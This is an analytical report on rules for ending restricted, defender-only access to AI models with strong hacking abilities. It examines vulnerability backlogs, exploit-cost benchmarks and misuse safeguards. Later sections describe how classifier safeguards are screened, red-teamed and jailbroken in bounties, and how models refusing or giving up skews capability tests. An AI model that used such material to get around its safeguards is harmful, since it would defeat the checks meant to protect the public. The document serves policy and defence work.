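OpenBSD also shows why a decline in reported flaws is hard to interpret. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found there had been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it stayed hidden for another two decades. As with Firefox, but over a much longer time, rarer reports may mean that searchers have found most of the flaws, or only most of those their methods can detect.

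#### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Direct estimates of rediscovery vary. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. At that rate, outsiders would take five years to find a quarter of it. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records for browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. Different samples probably explain much of the gap, since many people search popular browsers for flaws, while holders of a private stockpile have good reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find.

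Both estimates date from when people did nearly all the searching. Anthropic wrote in November, when it shortened its disclosure deadlines, that it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved, but it published no rate. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed at the time. In an earlier post, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

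The ledger's duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the increase shows that Claude models often rediscover their own finds. VulnCheck also takes it as a sign that outsiders were finding the bugs first, but this is a misreading, because Claude's rediscoveries are weak evidence of how often an attacker would find the same bugs.

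If rediscovery is becoming common, Rescorla's worry is much weaker, because each repair removes a flaw that an attacker would soon have found. But attackers, including those without access to the restricted model, are then also more likely to find the flaws that are still waiting for repair. A long wait for the backlog to clear gives them more time to do so.

### Estimating what nobody has found

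The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 120 flaws in a program. Another team searches the same version separately and finds 100, of which 40 are on the first team's list. The first team had therefore already found 40% of what the second team found. If it had found 40% of everything, the total is

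120 × 100 / 40 = 300.

The estimated total number of flaws is the number the first team found times the number the second team found, divided by the number both found. Here that is 120 × 100 / 40, or 300. The teams have found 180 different flaws (120 + 100 − 40), so about 120 remain to be found. With 40 flaws found by both teams, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of about 240 to 350.

The formula assumes that the flaws stay the same between searches, that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw, that the searches are independent, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each of two teams finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 100 flaws, and on average 64 easy flaws and 2 hard ones are found by both. The formula gives 100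 × 100 / 66, or about 152, but the true total is 300. The estimate leaves out nearly half of the flaws, almost all of them hard ones.

Two language models with similar training are likely to make the estimate too low, since they probably find the same flaws easy to spot. Searches that cover different parts of a program make the estimate far too high, because they find few of the same flaws. The formula can't be used on the Firefox results. Mozilla had presumably fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found before Mythos Preview began, so the second search couldn't find them again.

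The overlap between two searches is more useful as a trigger than the total number of flaws. The rule could require a second team, using different tools, to search the original version of each program. If 90% of the serious flaws it finds are already on the list, the list is reasonably complete for searchers of that ability. If only 40% are, fixing everything on the list would still leave many serious flaws unfixed. The second team should include skilled people as well as models, to reduce the chance that both searches miss the same flaws.

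### Checking the count

Outsiders have trouble verifying a backlog because the flaws that matter most are the ones nobody should publish. Anthropic addresses this by publishing cryptographic hashes, which serve as fingerprints, as it has done since April. It computes each hash from a document that names the project, describes the flaw, and gives its location, severity and steps to reproduce it. After disclosure, anyone can download the document and confirm that it matches the hash.

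If a developer published the fingerprints of all the flaws on its list on the first day, it couldn't later quietly replace a difficult flaw with an easy one. But a fingerprint doesn't show that a flaw is real, or that the developer listed everything it found. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates.

Anthropic has also withdrawn 419 entries by VulnCheck's count, which together with the duplicates make up more than a quarter of the ledger. When Anthropic withdraws an entry or marks it as a duplicate before revealing it, the public sees only the fingerprint and a date. There may be a good reason in every case, but if the defender-only period ended when the backlog was fixed, each withdrawal would bring that end closer, so an outside auditor should read the full record of every one.

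Sampling can establish whether the listed flaws are real and whether the patches work. The security firms that Anthropic engaged had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2% as valid. That rate can't be assumed for the other 31,600, because the firms first reviewed the findings that seemed most serious. Anthropic also counts real bugs as valid when maintainers don't intend to fix them, and some of these are in code that an attacker could hardly reach. The curl team's rejections suggest how far a maintainer's judgment can differ.

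An auditor should draw a random sample of flaws after the developer has published the fingerprints. If the developer says that maintainers have fixed 90% of the list and the auditor finds fixes for 270 of 300 sampled flaws, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. Firms that have already reviewed thousands of flaws could easily check 300. The developer shouldn't choose or pay the auditor.

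Checking whether patches have been installed is harder than counting them. Anthropic acknowledges that its count of patches doesn't show whether people have widely installed them. The maker of a browser or phone can see which versions its users run, and researchers can scan the internet for servers that still run an old one. For factory equipment and cheap connected devices, often nobody knows which versions are in use. A rule for ending the period could require installation data only for products where it exists, as long as the rule lists those products beforehand and doesn't count the rest as protected.

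Public vulnerability databases are a poor measure of the backlog. Epoch AI tracked the flaws published by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, and found a spike. It attributes part of the increase to easier discovery and notes that the data omit flaws that people have found but not disclosed. The number of published flaws therefore rises when defenders find and disclose more of them, so waiting for it to fall before ending the period would penalise defenders for that work.

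### Shrinking the list without fixing anything

The easiest way to meet a target for fixing critical flaws is to lower their severity ratings. Garrity compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. At those rates, switching from Claude's ratings to the maintainers' on a list of 1,000 findings would reduce the number rated high or critical by about 400, even if no flaws were patched.

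The maintainers may be right, since they know how people use their software, but they may also have reasons to play down flaws in their own work. The rule for the trigger should therefore name the assessor in advance, preferably an outside firm, and keep later changes visible. Anthropic's ledger already does some of this. Its fingerprint seals the ratings that existed when Anthropic computed it, and the published entry marks any ratings that a reviewing firm later revises.

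Severity is an imperfect guide to danger. By 9 November VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic has exaggerated the threat, but the evidence is weak, because most attackers didn't have the restricted model and should rarely be able to exploit flaws that maintainers fix in time. The low count does suggest that a list should prioritize flaws that already have a working exploit.

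Closing a report as "won't fix" has a similar effect to lowering its severity. This is sometimes correct, for example when no outsider can reach the flawed code, but a tired volunteer might also do it just to get rid of the report. A flaw closed this way should count as open until an outside reviewer agrees that it is harmless.

A developer can also scan fewer projects, or let confirmed flaws pile up before reporting them, so that the number of open reports falls and the rate of repair looks respectable. Continued scanning can instead prolong the restriction. Anthropic intends to go on scanning open-source code for some time, and OSS Scanner will repeat its scans periodically. This is good for security, but if every new find joined the list, a developer could keep its model restricted for as long as it kept searching, without exaggerating anything.

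### A frozen list

To keep the list of flaws from growing indefinitely, the rule could name the products, the model version and a closing date for the search before the period begins. For example, it would cover every high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview found in forty named programs by the end of June and that an outside firm confirmed. The developer would release the capability when maintainers had fixed 90% of those flaws and 80% of the machines that auditors can observe ran the fixed versions. Flaws found later would still go to the maintainers but wouldn't delay the release.

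Anthropic's numbers show the difference between a frozen list and an open queue. If the list were frozen at the 1,094 serious flaws that reviewers had confirmed by 22 May, maintainers would have to fix 985 of them. They would finish around the end of February 2027 if all 75 existing patches were for flaws on the list and all later patches were too, at the observed rate of 23 a week. This is optimistic, because it assumes that maintainers work on nothing else and that Anthropic reports every flaw at once. Even so, maintainers would eventually finish the list, whereas the open queue would grow without limit at the same rates.

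Maintainers had responded to only 3,635 of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by November. A rule that required fixes for 95% of them would depend on hundreds of projects that hadn't replied, some of which may no longer have a maintainer. A lower share would avoid that problem but let maintainers leave the hardest flaws until last, and one unfixed flaw in a program that millions of servers run could matter more than a hundred others. So the rule might require action on every critical flaw and fixes for 90% of the rest. Where a product has no maintainer, the AI developer could pay someone else to write the patch, or the flaw could count as closed once the product's main users had removed the product.

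The choice of products matters even more. A developer could end the period sooner by picking forty well-funded programs, or delay the end by including a few abandoned ones. An outside body should choose the products before anyone sees the results, perhaps by how many other systems depend on each. Even a fair choice would leave out most software. Once the capability is public, attackers can aim it at a hospital's scheduling system or a small town's water controls, where nobody may have looked for flaws.

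A better list would also leave out flaws that the best public or open-weight models can find. Anthropic noted in May that generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Maintainers should fix those first, since attackers may already have them, but releasing the restricted model would add little to the danger from them. Fixing the flaws that only the restricted model can find does the most to lower h without lowering g. To identify them, a tester would run the best public model on the same code with the same budget and remove whatever it found from the list. As open-weight models improved, repeating this test would remove more flaws, and there would be less reason to delay release until the rest were fixed.

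## Ending when software has become harder to exploit

Under the exploitability trigger, the developer releases the cyber capability once important software has become hard enough to attack, even for someone who has the restricted model. Exploitability is measured by how much money, time and skill it takes to turn flaws in a piece of software into a working attack. The trigger uses this direct measure because fixing every flaw on a list may not make the next one any harder to find.

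The cost of exploiting software is close to what worried Anthropic. In May it warned that if someone released a model like Mythos Preview without safeguards, exploiting flawed software would soon become "dramatically cheaper and easier" for almost anyone. Most published tests of AI hacking can't show whether that danger has shrunk, because they compare models on unchanged software. The trigger needs a test that uses the same model to attack the same products again after their makers have repaired them.

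### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks appear repeatedly in 2026 results, and all of them use flaws that maintainers have already fixed. One of them, CyberGym, contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. A model passes a CyberGym task by reproducing the flaw, which usually means crashing the program (Lee and Brumley, *ExploitBench*, 2026). A model that can crash a video player may still be unable to take control of the computer it runs on.

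Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure that remaining distance. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. For each flaw, a model gets the vulnerable version, the patch that fixed it and 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. A grading program then checks for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code (the easiest) to running code of the attacker's choice (the hardest). For many of the steps in between, the grader hides random values in memory and checks whether the exploit can read or change them, so a model can't pass by claiming success.

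*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack that retrieves a secret from a protected part of the machine. Another AI system then reads the record to check whether the model used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them.

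| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ran its own code through 0 of 41 flaws | 15 of 898 (1.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 41 | 120 of 898 (13.4%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 | 157 of 898 (17.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Overall score of 100% | 42.4% |

The first three rows date from May. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the 100% score on 1 September. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 42.4% score, which may come from a different setup than the other ExploitGym results.

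These gains are large, but they don't show whether software is getting safer. Lee and Brumley kept every component of their test environments as it was on the date of the original experiment, so that other researchers could repeat it exactly. This is good practice for comparing models, but it means later repairs can't affect the score, and Astra would still score 100% even if Google made Chrome immune to every known attack.

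A lower score on newer flaws would be hard to interpret too. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen material about the 41 flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on that set. V8 may have become harder to exploit, but it's also possible that Astra had no answers to remember from training or that the 20 flaws were more difficult. During the same test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack, which suggests that V8 still has undiscovered flaws.

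### The same model against stronger defences

ExploitGym does include one experiment of the kind the trigger needs. For the main results, Wang and colleagues switched off several standard defences. One of these loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to aim. Another, the V8 sandbox, confines the damage from a flaw to a small area of memory. They then switched the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved:

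| Model | Exploits with defences off | Exploits with defences on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 71% |

Each row compares the same model on the same flaws, so the reduction comes mostly from the defences. Some of it may be luck, because a model that succeeds at a task once may fail on another try. The defences helped against all three models but stopped a smaller share of the stronger models' exploits. Mythos Preview with the defences on did almost as well as GPT-5.4 with them off, so a better model made up for most of the effect of defences that took decades of research to develop.

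The same paper supplies the figures for the most direct measure of exploitability:

cost per working exploit = total spending on all attempts / number of working exploits.

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for all 898. It succeeded on 120, so each exploit cost about $259. Successful attempts cost an average of only $22.99, but that excludes failed attempts, which an attacker would also have to pay for. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about $423 per exploit. The newer model therefore made exploits almost 40% cheaper without any change in the software.

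With the defences on, GPT-5.5's cost would be roughly $1,480 per exploit, assuming that it spent the same amount and solved none of the tasks it had failed before. That is almost six times its cost without them, and the increase is due to the defences. A trigger for ending the defender-only period could use cost per exploit, as long as it separated increases caused by defences from increases with other causes.

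Changes in model prices complicate the measure. Anthropic charged less than half as much for Mythos 5 as for Mythos Preview, though it described the newer model as comparable or somewhat stronger. Any attack that used the same number of tokens therefore cost less than half as much. A tester should use constant prices to measure changes in the software, and the price customers would pay to decide whether an attack is expensive enough.

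### AISI's simulated networks

AISI also tests whether models can take over whole networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later completed once. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

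A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to complete. With ten attempts each, the increase from 3 successes to 6 could be chance, but the Cooling Tower result suggests a real improvement. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a rule that keeps the model constant has to specify the exact version.

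AISI warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by the time of the Kimi K3 tests, one of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had gone through a security review. AISI expected the test to hold for "a lot longer" than it did, according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, and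 that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Three conditions of the test affect what these costs mean for a trigger:

- AISI switched the models' cyber safeguards off. This suits the trigger, because a general release of the cyber capability would give attackers a model that answers such requests. It also means that the result doesn't describe the public version of Astra.
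- Nobody was defending the network, so the attack was probably cheaper than it would be against a company that watches for intruders. The difference could be large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51%.
- A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The $168 may therefore leave out part of the cost of breaking in.

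To use Zero Energy for this trigger, AISI would have to correct the error, close the routes that the models found and run the same version of GPT-6.2 Astra again. If the median cost rose from $168 to $5,000, the repairs would have made the network about 30 times as expensive to attack. The December results give only the cost before any repairs.

### Prices, incidents and predictions

Economists and security agencies have other ways to measure how easily attackers can exploit software. All were developed for other purposes, and most would have the same problem if used as a trigger for ending the defender-only period.

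#### The market price of a new flaw

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Stuart Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a product's security by the price of a new flaw in it on an open market. The product's maker offers a reward for an unknown flaw and raises the reward until someone reports one. If nobody accepts $50,000 for several months but somebody accepts $60,000, finding a flaw probably costs skilled people between those amounts.

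Google's v8CTF program pays $10,000 for the first working exploit for a given V8 flaw, even if the flaw is already known. If people claim the reward regularly, writing an exploit costs them less than $10,000, but nobody can tell from a fixed reward how much less.

Prices also depend on buyers. In its 2019 price list, the exploit broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a way to break into a phone. In 2024 it offered up to $7 million for iPhones. Phones may have become harder to attack, but governments may also have become willing to pay more. A better AI model can lower the price of an exploit even if the product hasn't changed, because more people can then supply one. A reward may also go unclaimed simply because few researchers tried to earn it.

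#### Time from disclosure to first attack

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures the average number of days between a flaw becoming public and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Much of that fall is probably a real deterioration, but the average includes only flaws that attackers went on to use.

Safer software can look much worse when judged by the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw. Suppose they exploit an easy flaw after 2 days and a difficult one after 60, for an average of 31. If better defences then make the difficult attack impossible, the average falls to 2.

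#### Known exploited vulnerabilities

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. It adds a flaw when there is a public identifier for it, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear way to deal with it. A rule for ending the defender-only period could be based on the number of new entries each quarter that affect important products.

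CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is public, so anyone can check the count, and the agency has no stake in an AI developer's release date. But the count misses attacks that nobody detects, and it includes each flaw only once, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. It can also rise because investigators have become better at noticing attacks.

#### Predicted exploitation

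The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published flaw a probability that attackers will try to use it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, updates the scores daily with a machine-learning model trained on records of past attacks. Adding the scores gives the expected number of flaws that attackers will use. If a product has 50 flaws with a 2% score each, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one attack is

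1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%,

if the flaws are independent.

Peter Mell of NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA turned these predictions into an estimate of the past in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025). Their measure, LEV, combines a flaw's EPSS scores for successive 30-day periods:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A flaw that scored 2% in each of 12 periods has about a 22% chance of having been exploited already. LEV can help estimate how many flaws are missing from CISA's catalogue. However, any errors in EPSS carry over into LEV, which also treats the periods as independent. Mell and Spring asked for industry data to test how well it works. Neither measure covers zero-days, because EPSS only scores published flaws.

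#### Why attacks are a poor guide to release

The main problem with counting or predicting attacks is that most attackers don't have the restricted model. Their attacks show how much harm happens during the restriction (g in the earlier test), while the trigger is supposed to measure how much would happen after release (h).

Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that autumn show how misleading this could be. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Early in November the agency's head said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, and experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three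 weeks later the agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, using cheap open models and illegally resold access.

A rule based on incidents might have ended the restriction in September because attacks were low, or extended it in November because they were rising. Neither would have been a good reason. The low number of attacks in September didn't show what attackers could do with Mythos 5, and if other models are already contributing to the rise, restricting Mythos 5 may prevent a smaller share of attacks.

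The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch may owe more to OpenAI's default filters than to software being hard to exploit. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with those filters on, it made no progress on any exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe, but that argument doesn't account for the filters.

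### Proofs that a kind of flaw is absent

A formal proof can show that a certain kind of flaw doesn't exist, while a test can show only that one attacker failed to find a flaw. To write a proof, someone states a property precisely, for example that a program never writes outside the memory set aside for it, and gives a mathematical argument that the code has this property for every allowed input. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step.

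Formal verification has historically been so slow that few projects attempted it. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude had to patch bugs before the proof would work.

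Unlike the other measures, a proof used as a trigger remains valid as models get stronger. If a program truly can't write outside its memory, a stronger model can't make it do so. Outsiders can also run the proof checker themselves, without access to the restricted model or any secret list of flaws.

The difficulty is that each proof leaves a lot out. One of Anthropic's examples proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. Other software can still use a proven library wrongly, and a new version needs a new proof. Proofs about code also assume that the processor behaves as described, an assumption that the Spectre and Meltdown attacks violated.

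Memory errors are only one kind of flaw. Google and Microsoft have each estimated that memory errors accounted for about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in some of their major products. Removing all of them would be a great improvement but would leave the other roughly 30%, including mistakes in how a program checks a password or certificate. A developer could also choose to prove a property so weak that the proof does little to show the software is secure.

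Proofs are best used for a narrow requirement, such as memory safety in the code that reads files and messages from strangers in the twenty most widely used products. An outside body should define the exact property to be proved. A product could also meet the requirement if its makers rewrite that code in a language that prevents memory errors.

### A test built for the trigger

To find out whether software in general has become harder to exploit, someone has to attack a sample of it repeatedly. A workable version could go like this:

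1. An outside body publishes a list of 600 important products. It includes routers, medical devices and factory controllers as well as browsers and operating systems.
2. Every quarter, testers secretly draw 60 products from the list, leaving out any they have tested in the past year.
3. They set up the version that most users currently run, with the usual defences on. They also set up the version from the first day of the defender-only period.
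4. They give one stored version of the restricted model the same tools every time, with no internet access. It works on each product until it has built a working exploit from scratch or has spent $20,000.
5. The trigger is met when the median cost for current versions stays above a threshold for two quarters in a row.

Testing the old versions keeps the comparison fair even if the products drawn this quarter are easier to attack than last quarter's. If the model needs $4,000 for the old versions and $10,000 for the current ones, the products have become more expensive to attack. The stored model's training must have ended before the period began, because otherwise its training data might include flaws that researchers published later.

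The testers should leave out recently tested products, which will be safer than the average product on the list because the testers will have reported every flaw they found to the makers.

The median cost of breaking into a product is a better measure than the mean because the model won't break into every product. If it fails on one after spending $20,000, nobody knows whether success would have cost $21,000 or $2 million. Calculating the mean requires that figure, but calculating the median only requires that the model break into more than half of the products.

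But attackers choose their targets, and many will go for the cheapest, so the rule should also limit the share of products that the model can break cheaply. For example, the limit could be 10% of products for under $1,000. The cost threshold should also be higher for products with many users, because exploits for them are worth more to attackers. Spending $50,000 on an exploit would be well worth it for a browser, but not for one small company's scheduling software.

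Sixty products are enough to detect large changes but not small ones. Suppose about two-thirds of products have costs within a factor of 4.5 of the median. A measured median of $10,000 then has a 95% range of roughly $6,200 to $16,100. Testers would need to measure a median of about $13,000 to be confident that the true median exceeds a threshold of $8,000. Running the model on both versions would cost at most $2.4 million a quarter, which is affordable compared with the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing.

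#### Two quarters with invented numbers

This example uses a threshold of $8,000 and five products instead of 60. Model A is the restricted model at the start of the period, and the developer introduces a stronger model, Model B, in the second quarter.

| Product | Model A, first-quarter software | Model A, second-quarter software | Model B, second-quarter software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Over $20,000 | Over $20,000 | $9,000 |
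| Operating system | $12,000 | Over $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Mail server | $4,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Remote-access gateway | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Home router | $300 | $300 | $100 |
| **Median** | **$4,000** | **$10,000** | **$3,000** |

For Model A, the median cost rises by a factor of 2.5, so the software really has become harder to exploit. For the same second-quarter software, Model B needs only 0.3 times as much money as Model A. Multiplying the two gives

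$4,000 × 2.5 × 0.3 = $3,000.

If the testers had used the newest model each quarter, they would have found that attacks had become 25% cheaper and concluded that defenders had achieved nothing. With Model A, they find that the median has passed the threshold.

The second conclusion is the right one for deciding whether to release Model A's capability, because attackers would gain that capability. Model B would need its own test. The median alone isn't enough, because the home router in the table is no harder to attack than before. Under the limit on cheap targets, the trigger wouldn't yet be met.

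### Ways to cheat

As with the backlog, the choice of products can decide the result. Well-funded browsers and phones would raise the median, while cheap connected devices would lower it. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that AI had found many flaws in such devices. The body that writes the list should therefore set the share of each type of product before the first test.

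The rule has to specify the settings for each product, because even a fair list can mislead if it describes the products loosely. Irregular found that Astra couldn't break into "fully hardened targets", while OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser. Both may be correct, because "hardened" can mean many different settings.

Software can also look safer than it is if testers don't try hard enough to exploit it. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 built only 7 exploits, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. Testers who rely on a model that gives up or refuses would overestimate the cost of exploiting weak software. A short time limit can also hide exploits. The main ExploitGym test ended after two hours, but Mythos Preview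 was still producing new exploits well after that point.

Small changes to the setup can have a similar effect. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code through 18 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, or 21 when runs with extra prompts were included. To catch such problems, the testers could use old benchmarks, running the stored model on part of ExploitBench each quarter. Neither the model nor the software would have changed, so a lower score would mean something is wrong with the test. An auditor could also hide a few known flaws in the quarterly sample and reject the results if the testers miss too many of them.

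The developer shouldn't run the test itself. Anthropic ran the ExploitGym trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with Claude as the only judge, whereas two different AI judges scored all the other models. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave the records to Lee and Brumley to verify. These arrangements are reasonable for research, but a decision to end a restriction should rely on outside testers with their own access to the unrestricted model. AISI's tests of Astra show that a developer can provide such access.

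Finally, software makers could concentrate on securing the products they expect testers to choose. Keeping each quarter's draw secret makes this harder. If the makers respond by improving all 600 products on the list, the rule has achieved much of its purpose, though software outside the list may be no safer. Testers could check this by adding a few unlisted products each quarter and comparing the cost of exploiting them with the cost for listed products.

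### When attackers improve faster than defenders

If the rule always used the newest model, the threshold might never be met. Suppose that repairs double the cost of an attack every D months, while better models halve it every A months. After t months, a starting cost of C₀ becomes

C₀ × 2^(t/D − t/A).

With D at 12 and A at 6, the cost halves every year even though defenders make steady progress. It rises only if D is smaller than A, which defenders can't count on. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and measured how much money the models could steal in simulation. Since Opus 4.5, the amount had doubled every 0.7 months. This measures theft from a small number of contracts, so it can't be used for A, but it suggests how quickly attack skills can grow.

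Keeping the model fixed removes A from the formula, but new code and abandoned products can still keep the trigger from being met, as they can with the backlog. The tools used with a stored model can also improve. If someone finds a better way to direct Mythos Preview in 2027, its attacks could become cheaper, and attackers would use that method after release. Testers should therefore use the original tools to measure changes in the software, but repeat the final test with the best tools available.

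The threshold may also be too high to reach in a reasonable time. The quarterly results would show this fairly early. If Model A's median cost were still close to $4,000 after a year of repairs, another year probably wouldn't help much, and the developer would need some other reason to keep the restriction.

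## Ending when safeguards against misuse are strong enough

Under the safeguards trigger, a developer releases a restricted model once its safeguards can keep the public from misusing it to attack software. The developer doesn't have to wait for defenders to patch vulnerabilities, even if the world's software is as vulnerable as it was when the defender-only period began.

Anthropic has applied this condition. It had made general access to Mythos-level capabilities depend on safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and on 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called "now robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company released this public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient.

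### What this trigger releases

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers it. The public therefore got a better model for coding and research, but with roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8. Anthropic ended the restriction on the model but kept its cyber capability limited to defenders.

The earlier test shows why developers can take this step so soon. Suppose public access to the full capability would add 60 units of harm a month, and safeguards let a tenth of it through. Releasing the model with safeguards then adds only 6 units. If the public's ordinary uses of the model are worth 20, release makes sense even though some attackers succeed. But if someone finds a way past all the safeguards and the developer can't close it, the added harm rises to 60, and software will not have become any safer in the meantime.

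Releasing the hacking functions themselves is much harder. Anthropic published a scheme after Fable 5's return in July that sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
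| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching, responding to an attack | Allow |

Anthropic expects to block the high-risk category "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". That depends on who the user is, which the wording of a request often doesn't reveal. Better identity checks would give more verified users access, but they wouldn't lead to a general release. For exploit-building, safeguards may therefore never be strong enough to end the defender-only period, however good the classifiers become.

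According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, anyone can use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as they already could with Opus 5. The model's classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. The distinction is imperfect, since attackers can read open-source code too, but it shows how a developer could release cyber functions one at a time.

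### The evidence for Fable 5

Fable 5 screens requests in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, picks out suspicious conversations. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block them. In a test where nobody was trying to evade these safeguards, they flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, after 27 turns on average, according to the Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026).

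Anthropic also reported in its launch post that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Most of those hours were spent attacking a different model, which weakens the evidence about Fable 5. According to the system card, the public competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and participants succeeded on two individual tasks in about 100,000 attempts. Fable 5 faced 2,000 submissions in a private competition, and none succeeded. Participants also had no programming access to the model, so they couldn't run the highly automated attacks that a paying customer might.

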